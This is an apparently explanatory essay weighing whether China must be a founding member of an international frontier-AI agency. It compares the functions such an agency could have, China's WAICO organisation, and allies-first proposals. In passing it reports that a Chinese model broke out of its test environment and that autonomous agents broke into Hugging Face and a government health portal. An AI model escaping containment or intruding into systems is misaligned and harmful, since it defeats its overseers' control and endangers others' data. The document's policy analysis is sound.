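# Whether China must be a founding member of an international AI agency

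## The question, the kinds of agency and what founding membership gives

An international AI agency would be a standing body, set up by states, that assesses, makes rules for or inspects frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers have proposed such bodies for several years, arguing that the effects of a serious accident or misuse would cross borders. They disagree about which states must belong, and above all about China. Some hold that China must be a founding member, meaning a state that negotiates and signs the agency's charter. Others would let China accept the finished charter later, or would set up the agency without China.

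Delegates from perhaps thirty governments would have to decide which models the agency's charter covers, whether it excludes military systems, what developers must report and how quickly, who may enter a data center, how many votes it takes to adopt a rule, and what happens to a member that breaks one. If China takes part in the drafting, Beijing and Washington must both accept the wording of each of those clauses. Without China, the text will probably be finished sooner and be stricter, but it won't bind any of the Chinese companies that build frontier models.

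The conference is hypothetical for now. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI the same day, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. So the argument over membership is partly about what to do if Washington changes its mind, and partly about which smaller steps would make an agency easier to found later.

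### Who builds frontier AI

The dispute concerns China rather than India or Brazil because nearly every company at or near the frontier is American or Chinese. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Over ten days in November 2026 they released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models, all of them closed-weight (customers use the model online and cannot download it), according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). China's main developers include Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the strongest Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. Chinese companies have tended to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot released Kimi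 K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, this way in July, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). This tendency may be weakening, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba held back the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. In October Beijing also proposed export controls with thresholds that include two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds, though Shivam (2026) stresses in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the rules are not final. Meanwhile, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In August, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against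 control.

### Five things an agency might do

How much an agency needs China depends on what the agency is for. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists eight possible functions and divides them among four model institutions. For instance, a Commission on Frontier AI would build consensus about risks, while an Advanced AI Governance Agency would set safety norms and monitor compliance. The five functions that matter for the membership question are scientific assessment, technical standards, incident notification, inspection, and limits on development.

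Scientific assessment means gathering evidence on what frontier models can do and how they fail, then publishing an account that governments can share. An agency could do most of this without Beijing, especially for models with open weights, which any laboratory with enough computing power can download and test. The British government's AI Security Institute has already tested Kimi K3, which broke out of its test environment, according to Ding and Anderson. Closed Chinese models and models still in development are harder to test because the developer has to grant access. Beijing would also probably give less weight to a report that no Chinese scientists helped write, which is a real drawback if the report is meant to help prepare for a treaty.

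Technical standards set out how to test a model, how to protect its weights from theft and which test results should stop a release. A group of allies can write these standards and impose them on anyone who sells in their markets, including Chinese companies. But allied regulators can't control what those companies sell in China, and they have little control over an open-weight model once thousands of users have copies. China could also back a different set of standards through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists aligning national AI strategies among WAICO's tasks. Allies can therefore set standards for their own markets without a Chinese vote, but they need one to set standards for the whole world.

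Incident notification is a duty to warn other governments when an AI system has caused serious damage or escaped its operators' control. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that a channel between Washington and Beijing would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and they would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally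 attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson adds that both leaders should learn quickly of an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

A channel for notifying other governments of AI accidents must include China, at least for the most dangerous cases, in which the United States or China mistakes the other's accident for an attack. This does not require China to found an agency, because two governments can run such a channel on their own with a secure line and a few engineers.

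Inspection means that the agency's own staff or instruments check what happens inside a company or a data center. Inspectors can enter a country only with its government's consent, so an agency without China could not inspect sites there. It could still develop its methods on its members' territory and might later have a tested procedure to offer China, but Beijing might distrust that procedure because no Chinese engineers helped design it.

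Limits on development require the most of a government. An agency might cap the computing power used in a single training run, or ban training some kinds of system until adequate tests exist. A state that observes such a limit loses ground to a rival that ignores it, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a limit that does not bind the other. The case for including China looks strongest for this function.

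The United States and its allies can slow Chinese developers without China's agreement by restricting the supply of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, delayed its releases because it had less access to these chips. But such restrictions work only as long as China lacks good substitutes (DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips), and they don't show outsiders how Chinese companies use the chips they have. An agreed limit would also need numerical thresholds. China's draft export controls include one, a training computation of 10^26 operations, so Beijing is evidently willing to regulate this way. However, the draft restricts exports and doesn't limit what a company may train.

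### What a founder gets that a later entrant does not

If a group of states founds the agency and China joins five years later, China will have missed the drafting. Founders decide what counts as a frontier model or a reportable incident, and they trade one clause against another. A government may, for example, accept inspection in return for a narrower list of sites that inspectors can visit. A state that wants to join later receives a finished document and, unless it has unusual leverage, must accept it as written or stay out.

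States also settle many other matters before an organization opens. For example, UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on trade law, has been preparing an advisory centre on investment disputes. The agenda includes the location of the headquarters, with presentations by governments that want to host it, as well as legal immunities, classes of membership, fees, the composition of the executive committee, and the threshold at which the statute enters into force. States founding an AI agency would have to settle much the same matters. A country that is absent when the others set the formula for the executive committee may later get no seat, or one seat among many.

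Hosting the headquarters brings practical advantages as well as prestige. The host government negotiates the terms on which the organization operates, its officials see the staff every week, and its citizens can apply for jobs without moving abroad. China has these advantages at WAICO, which has its seat in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Early staff also have lasting influence, because the first director hires the department heads, who write the procedures that their successors inherit. Countries can still propose departments at that stage. Iran proposed one for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

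Voting rules are probably the largest prize, because they are so hard to change afterwards. The World Trade Organization shows how this works. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sets out the relevant articles of its founding agreement:

- Members decide by consensus, which exists if no member present formally objects. Voting is the fallback.
- A three-fourths majority can adopt an interpretation of the agreement, but members may not use interpretations to get around the rules on amendment.
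- An amendment to the decision-making article, or to the amendment rules themselves, takes effect only when every member accepts it.

A founder that dislikes consensus has its chance at the drafting table. After that, a single refusal keeps the rule in place.

The same example shows that admitting China late may not prevent deadlock, a body's failure to decide because one member can block. Under a consensus rule, a late entrant can object just as a founder can. Keeping China out of the drafting protects later decisions only if the founders write a different voting rule, such as a qualified majority, and China then agrees to join on those terms.

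Being called a founder is worth less than helping to write the agreement. Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement in July and became founding members. By November China's foreign ministry counted 38, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Iran describes itself as a founding member, although it signed in August, when the text was already a month old.

A country that joins late can still bargain if the other members badly want it to join. China could refuse to join until the founders reopen the charter. Founders who foresee this can reserve a seat for China and promise to review the charter when it joins, though Beijing would have to believe the promise. The United States has already received a similar invitation from China. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called on Washington in November to join WAICO.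 Washington would join under a charter it did not help write, which is roughly what those who want to start with the allies have in mind for China.

### Existing bodies, four positions and seven disagreements

Several bodies already do part of the work:

- The UN's scientific panel on AI brings together experts to assess the evidence on AI's effects and risks.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a place to discuss policy.
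- A network of national AI institutes, which the United States, Britain and several partners launched in 2024 without China, works on methods for testing models.
- WAICO promotes cooperation and wider access to AI; no G7 or EU state was among its first 29 signatories, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* pointed out.
- The US–China dialogue, a product of the September 2026 summit, covers risks and benefits and comes with a channel for incidents, in both governments' wording as quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

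None of these bodies inspects developers or caps what they train. Proposals to fill that gap take four positions on China:

- China in from the start. The charter conference waits until Beijing agrees to take part, and the text reflects what it will accept.
- The allies-first option. The United States and its allies found the agency and keep a seat open for China.
- A bilateral core. Washington and Beijing make an agreement between themselves, and other states join afterwards.
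- Parallel blocs. A US-aligned body and a Chinese-led one develop separately and might later link up or merge.

A government could mix these by function, with a bilateral line for incidents, say, and allied standards for testing. The choice is sharpest for inspection and for limits on development, where a state has to open its own facilities or hold back its own companies. Seven disagreements separate the positions:

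1. Whether a regime without China (the rules on frontier AI together with the bodies that apply them) could contain catastrophic risk. The allies-first option needs this to be true at least for some years.
2. What earlier cases suggest, in which the Soviet Union or China was in or out when states founded an international body.
3. How China behaves in UN technical bodies and consensus forums. The fear is deadlock, or else dilution, the weakening of rules until the least willing member accepts them.
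4. Whether the two governments mean the same thing by AI safety. If they do not, a common charter may cover less than its wording suggests.
5. Whether both could accept verification, the checks by which one party confirms that another keeps an agreement.
6. Whether sharing safety knowledge would help China more than the United States. This is a question of relative gains, what a state gets from cooperation compared with what its rival gets.
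7. What American law and politics would allow a president to sign, fund and keep in force, with China in the agency or outside it.

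## The case for having China in from the start

Those who want China in from the start rely on three premises to show that it must take part in the agency at all:

- A dangerous AI system built in one country can do harm in every other.
- China can build such a system.
- Countries inside the agency won't slow down their own companies while a capable country outside it carries on.

A China that accepted a finished charter in its fifth year, before any strict limits took effect, would satisfy all three. To show that China must be a founder, supporters need two more:

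- A state keeps rules it helped write better than rules that others hand to it.
- If the founders leave China out, China will organize a rival body.

### What its advocates have said

The best-known early statement of this case is *The AI power paradox* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. The essay argues that AI governance can have "no gaps" and proposes at least three regimes: a scientific panel, an arrangement to prevent an arms race between the major AI powers, and a board to deal with crises. Each would have to operate universally, "enjoying the buy-in of all major AI players", and the essay singles out China and the United States among the governments that need a seat. It also recommends bringing AI companies into rule-making from the outset. It would be reasonable to extend that recommendation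 to China, though the essay doesn't do so.

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reached a similar position in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which states that AI regimes must "span the globe to be effective". The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN, all serving in a personal capacity. Bremmer was one of its two rapporteurs, and the Chinese scholars Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan were members. The members looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

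But the same experts declined to recommend an agency. They thought nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. They also called selective membership understandable at an early stage, with global representation becoming more important as governance matures. This comes close to accepting that an agency could include only allies for its first few years. Yet the advisory body doubted that initiatives outsiders can join later, such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's AI convention, would become representative and legitimate fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

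In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (*Secretary-General*, UN text, 2026). He was referring to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that month and already includes China, not to a body with inspectors. He described China's own organization, WAICO, as a natural development of the governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023, rather than as a competitor. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs thanked him for coming to witness the signing (*Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026).

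Scientists have worked out a more gradual version. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese researchers. Their 2024 Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asks states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification. Its signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a sequence in which developers would first show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, such as replicating on their own or deceiving their creators. An international body would coordinate this work. Over time it could set standards and commit to ways of verifying them, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. "Truly global governance" would come last, although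 Chinese scientists have been among the plan's sponsors from the start.

Chinese officials ask for more than a seat at an agency designed elsewhere. In late September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance and said that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If the UN convened the founding conference, China would automatically take part in the drafting, so Beijing doesn't need to ask for founding membership. Some Americans reach a similar conclusion on the basis of US interests. The NonZero Newsletter, for instance, argues that the United States should draw China into an international effort to guide AI.

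### Why China must take part

Bremmer and Suleyman contrast AI with climate change. Because emissions add up, one country's cuts help even if its neighbor makes none. They argue that a single "breakout" algorithm, however, could do untold damage, so global AI governance is only as good as "the worst-governed country, company, or technology".

Taken literally, this argument would require every state on earth to join before an agency was worth founding, and even then one careless company could defeat it. A badly governed country is also a weak link only if someone there can produce or obtain a dangerous system. The advisory body itself observed that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive, even as the cost of any given system falls, so few countries can build at the frontier at any one time. But the essay argues that building and spreading are different problems. Governments may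 control the materials for training a model, but the finished model needs far fewer chips to run, and people can copy or steal it. Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its debut in 2023. The risk of spread is a good reason to include the few countries able to train a frontier model, including China, but a weaker reason to wait for all the countries in Guterres's slogan.

There is fairly strong evidence that China can build such systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had by then shown the much stronger o3. Chinese companies have stayed close behind since. A sceptic can reasonably reply that they still trail, and that if American companies reach each dangerous capability first, the United States and its allies have some time to write rules before China's participation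 matters.

How long the founders could wait for China depends on how quickly followers catch up. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that open-source teams had matched GPT-3 within three years, with models less than one-sixtieth its size. A system that can help design a pathogen is no safer because another country built one first. On this reasoning, the founders would eventually need China to join, even if the gap between the two countries gave them time to wait.

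The premise about slowing down has the widest support among people who build AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each developer does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, even if both would rather slow down together. The same reasoning applies to governments, and Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing both regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". Fortune (2026) reports that some experts propose solving this with an agreement like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check on the other.

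In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,224 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter does not name China, but it refers to pressure on "each company—and country" not to slow down alone (the newsletter thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they propose neither an agency nor a list of members.

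One signatory, OpenAI's head of strategic futures Dean Ball, did name China in his own comment. He wrote that the United States and China seemed like all one would need to begin with, which is closer to a bilateral core than to a conference of thirty governments. So the letter is good evidence that people at the frontier of AI believe the premise about slowing down, but it does not support the claim about founding membership.

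The Trump administration draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. It has argued that international governance would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This objection has some force even if China joins, because China would gain more by signing and then cheating than by staying out, which would keep everyone wary. Bremmer and Suleyman reply that a third party could monitor the most important inputs, above all advanced chips and data centers. Their case for including China therefore depends on verification that both governments would accept.

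The premise that nobody slows down alone is also not quite true. Fortune reports that the Trump administration spent two months restricting frontier systems and releasing them selectively, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. A supporter can reply that holding back a product for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than limiting what a company may develop. That seems right, so the narrower premise is that a country with a comfortable lead may accept short or mild restraints by itself, but probably not long or severe ones.

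If the founders want the charter itself to impose burdensome limits, they will need China to sign on the first day. China could sign a text that others had drafted, but no great power is likely to accept such limits without negotiating them. For this one function, the case for China's participation is therefore nearly a case for making it a founding member.

### Why China must be a founder

One argument for including China from the start is that it would be more likely to comply with rules it helped write. Chinese officials know which reports their companies could produce and which inspections their security services would block, so they can object to an unworkable clause before it becomes law. An official who gave up one demand to win another also has a reason to defend the agreement when a ministry at home wants to ignore it. And it is awkward for a government to denounce a text as foreign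 interference when its own diplomats went through it line by line.

China has people who could do this work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. The advisory body argued that the other drafters would also benefit, because people who don't think alike are better at anticipating threats. It also argued that future red lines will be enforceable only with global buy-in and monitoring.

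Bremmer and Suleyman expect companies that help write the rules to need less costly regulation afterwards. This applies imperfectly to states, because a company that breaks a rule can end up in court and a great power usually can't. China's willingness to follow the rules therefore matters more, but the agency would have few ways to enforce them if that willingness faded.

However, a state may have a good record of compliance because it helped write the rules and made sure they required little of it. To tell whether authorship itself improves compliance, one would have to compare equally demanding rules, some written with the state in question and some without it, and no such comparison exists yet for frontier AI. One of the advisory body's own examples also suggests that states will follow rules they didn't write if ignoring them does them enough harm. The G7 set up the Financial Action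 Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its recommendations won acceptance far beyond the founding group because a country that ignores them damages its reputation.

Supporters can answer that such pressure works less well on China, which has a huge home market and its own AI developers. But they don't rely only on China having helped write the rules. Bremmer and Suleyman want leaving the regime to have consequences severe enough to deter noncompliance, and the IDAIS scientists would use access to markets as leverage. Helping write the rules probably matters most for conduct that foreigners can't easily observe, such as what happens inside a Chinese data center, where the agency would depend on local officials who want the rules to work.

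Having more countries help write the agency's rules also brings in more agendas. Brookings reports that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level. A supporter who cares mainly about frontier risks therefore has reason to want China, but not every other country, among the founders.

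If China were left out, it could build a rival body by offering membership, training and open models to countries that other initiatives have passed over. Those countries would have little reason to prefer a charter written by the G7. If the rival body adopted looser rules, companies and governments could choose between the two. The advisory body warned in 2024 that the world might split into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". In July 2026 Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

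WAICO is also the main difficulty for this premise, because it already exists and China is unlikely to close it in exchange for a seat elsewhere. It isn't clear that exclusion led China to create it, either. Xi announced the initiative behind it in 2023, before the United States and its partners launched their network of AI institutes without China, although the G7 had already begun its Hiroshima process.

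Supporters can still argue that the agency's choice of founders would influence what WAICO becomes. If China were in the agency, WAICO might stick to cooperation and wider access and leave the rules for frontier models to the agency, whereas Beijing would have a reason to write competing rules in WAICO if China were outside. Guo's readiness to work through both the UN and a dialogue with Washington suggests that Beijing does not insist on a single forum, but neither he nor Xi has committed China to leaving frontier rules to the agency.

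## The case for starting with the United States and its allies and keeping a seat for China

People who would start with the United States and its allies can accept that China will eventually have to take part, but they deny that it has to help write the charter. In their view, a smaller group could agree on strict rules sooner, show that the rules work, and then make China an offer good enough to accept.

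The promise of a seat separates this option from simply denying China the technology. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control", which would keep cutting-edge AI from everyone outside a small club of US allies. The allies-first option also begins with a club, but its members have to want China to join eventually. The best-known proposals of this kind are vague about when China would join.

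### Why leave China out of the drafting

The United States and its allies would probably finish a charter faster without China. They would still argue about money and military systems, but many of them already share secrets, and a company will more readily open its data center to inspectors from a friendly country. Their rules would also bind the leading American developers from the day the charter took effect.

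The same countries control most of what a developer needs. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe accounted for more than 90 percent of the semiconductor supply chain's value. Taiwan's TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thought China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A group that controls these supplies can refuse them to a country that ignores its rules.

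Supporters of this approach also fear that China, as a founder, would weaken the charter or demand concessions for signing it. Suppose a draft charter gives developers 24 hours to report an AI system that escapes their control, and Beijing will accept only voluntary reports. If the conference works by consensus, the other governments must drop the deadline or end the conference without a charter. Beijing could also demand an end to chip export controls in exchange for its signature. Whether China behaves this way in UN bodies is disputed, but the allies would avoid the risk by writing the charter without China.

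If China is left out, though, another country may take its place as the least willing member. The US government currently opposes global regulation, so an allied conference held today would probably weaken its text to suit the United States. The argument for speed and strictness holds only if the American government wants strict rules. It also depends on the founders adopting majority voting before China joins. Otherwise, they will only have postponed the risk of deadlock.

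### O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, modeled his plan on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. (The Soviet Union helped found the nuclear agency that followed, so the precedent is an awkward one for leaving out a rival.) Members of O'Keefe's framework would make three commitments:

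- They regulate frontier AI at home. A model without dangerous capabilities stays outside the agreement, while one that could threaten global security faces rules on whether and how its developer may release it. Governments find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.
- They share the benefits, for instance through subsidized access to models, computing capacity or cash. States that would receive this help take part from the beginning and say what they want.
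- They prevent nonmembers from developing or obtaining high-risk systems, using security rules for model weights, export controls and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips.

A central organization would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organization's experts and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

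O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept this package, but he does not decide whether to admit only democracies. He warns that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the framework "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". By then the founders would have lost much of what they had to offer, so it would be a bad time to start negotiating. This is a reason to set terms for China early, while it still wants the chips, although O'Keefe does not draw that conclusion himself.

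Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would make China an offer once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) calls for the US government to lead a project to build it, joined by close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would get peaceful uses of the technology in return for not building their own. Under the offer to China, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits, and Beijing would accept limits on what it built. This is closer to terms for the losing side than to a reserved seat, and the plan requires China not to respond while the American lead becomes decisive.

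Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed what he called an entente, a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, slow its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority through AI. It would offer the technology's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its isolated adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Under this plan, China could join on the same terms as other countries, but it would have to give up the race.

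His position in September 2026 was less sequential. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He sets out three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
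- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He adds that governments and companies need not take the steps in order, so talks with China could begin before the democracies had finished. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the third step has four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The bioweapons ban would require little of China's developers, so it is a plausible place to start.

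The essay also says that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026) and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Amodei wants to keep China from buying the best chips and chipmaking equipment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He repeated both positions in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, has an interest in the American lead and has itself argued that democracies should lead in AI and shape the rules that govern it.

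O'Keefe comes closest to designing an agency. Amodei's three steps could lead to one, and evaluators who had worked inside American companies would have methods to offer it. But the steps don't include a charter that China could sign.

### How China would weigh the offer

Once the founders have a charter, they attach benefits to membership, or costs to staying out. China then compares the two positions. If it declines, the founders can improve the terms or wait. In symbols, China joins when

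b − c > w − p

where b is what membership brings, c is the cost of obeying the rules, w is what China gains by remaining outside, and p is the damage that the founders do to outsiders and stop doing to members. The founders can raise b with better access to markets, chips or warnings about accidents. They can raise p with new restrictions, or lower c by reopening the charter.

The last part of the definition of p matters a great deal, because export controls give China no reason to join, however much they hurt, if it would face the same controls inside the agency. O'Keefe's plan does give China a reason to join, at least a China that his framework would admit, because compliance brings access to the chips. Amodei's combination mostly doesn't. He has other reasons for keeping the controls, above all to preserve the American lead, but the founders can't both keep the controls permanently and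 offer to lift them if China joins.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The threat works only if Washington would stop throttling once China agreed.

Strict rules also make staying out more attractive. If the founders slow their own companies, a country that trails them gets a chance to catch up, which raises w. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to the newspaper, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end it. A model with four parameters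 can't show what Beijing would do, but the incentive is easy to recognize. Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think AI systems that can rapidly improve themselves are still far off, and that the companies are trying to move faster. They would see little reason to give up a chance to close the gap.

An allied agency could place only mild limits on its members until China joined, but it would then lose some of the strictness that was supposed to justify starting without China. It could still adopt demanding rules on testing, security and incident reports, which delay a leading developer less than a cap on training does.

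Beijing may also expect a better offer if it waits a year, because export controls do less damage as Chinese chipmakers improve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the founders cannot spend five years perfecting their agency before approaching Beijing.

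### What would make the seat believable

It costs nothing to promise China a seat, so Beijing would look for arrangements that were hard to withdraw:

- The charter sets admission tests based on conduct, such as reporting incidents and admitting inspectors. A test that only democracies could pass would amount to a permanent exclusion.
- A fixed majority admits new members. If every founder has a veto, each can add a demand of its own, and Chinese officials remember that their country needed fifteen years to enter the world trade system.
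- The charter reserves a place on the executive committee and states how many votes come with it.
- Named benefits, including the end of particular export restrictions, begin on a set date after inspectors confirm compliance.
- Chinese scientists can observe the agency's technical work before their government decides.

Even with all of this in writing, the founders would have a motive to back out. Every year that China stays outside under export controls may lengthen their lead, and Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will be slow to certify that its rival has passed. Lifland proposes a signal that would demand more of the United States. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard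 bargaining over an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to keep racing, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Such a pause would be more convincing than a clause in a charter, but it would also give China the opening that the Leuven model describes.

Another difficulty is that Chinese officials would see a charter finished without them as a demand, even if the founders think of it as an open invitation. The officials would have had no chance to change the clauses on inspection and penalties, and restrictions on chips would continue until China signed.

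China's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests how it might respond to an agency that starts without it. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it aimed to shut China out of global AI governance. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

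This evidence is only suggestive, because Amodei was not offering China a seat in an agency and a state newspaper might attack almost any American plan. But Schaefer's point applies to a charter that justifies its restrictions by the danger of Chinese AI. A charter that set the same limits for every developer and named no country would be easier for Beijing to sign. It might also reduce what a critic of Amodei, in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, calls the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and each keeps responding to the other.

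The founders could also agree to reopen the text. Reopening all of it might only delay the dilution they had hoped to avoid, while refusing to reopen any of it would leave the demand unmet. A sensible compromise would be to keep a short list of core duties, such as reporting and inspection, and renegotiate the rest with China, including committee seats, senior posts, the budget and the list of sites that inspectors may enter.

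The main advantage of starting with the United States and its allies is a better position if talks with China fail. The founders would still have a working agency, so they could refuse a bad compromise, whereas the failure of a founding conference that included China would leave no agency at all. They would also have trained staff and tested procedures, which Chinese engineers could examine before their government committed itself.

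### The network, the G7 process and Pax Silica

Allied governments already have some of what an international AI agency would need. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests on the same models, first to compare their methods and later to cover several languages and AI agents. An agency could adopt these testing procedures, but the network has no power to make a developer cooperate or to stop a release.

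The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025, the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, has collected voluntary reports from companies on how they follow the code. Dozens of countries outside the G7 support the process through a "friends group". An agency could turn parts of the code into binding rules, but it would then need inspectors, because companies now report on themselves.

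Pax Silica comes closest to O'Keefe's leverage. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain were among the early participants. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Qatar's membership shows that a country need not be a democracy to join. But the group exists to make its members less dependent on rivals, and it sets no safety rules that a country could follow in return for chips.

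None of the three has publicly set out terms on which China could join or reserved it a place. China attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023 and signed its declaration, so its absence from the network a year later was a step back. The network would probably be the easiest place to start bringing China in. For example, it could invite Chinese scientists to a joint test of an open-weight model without giving them access to any American company's secrets. Pax Silica would be the hardest, since its purpose is to reduce reliance on countries like China.

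### Whether WAICO has made the offer too weak

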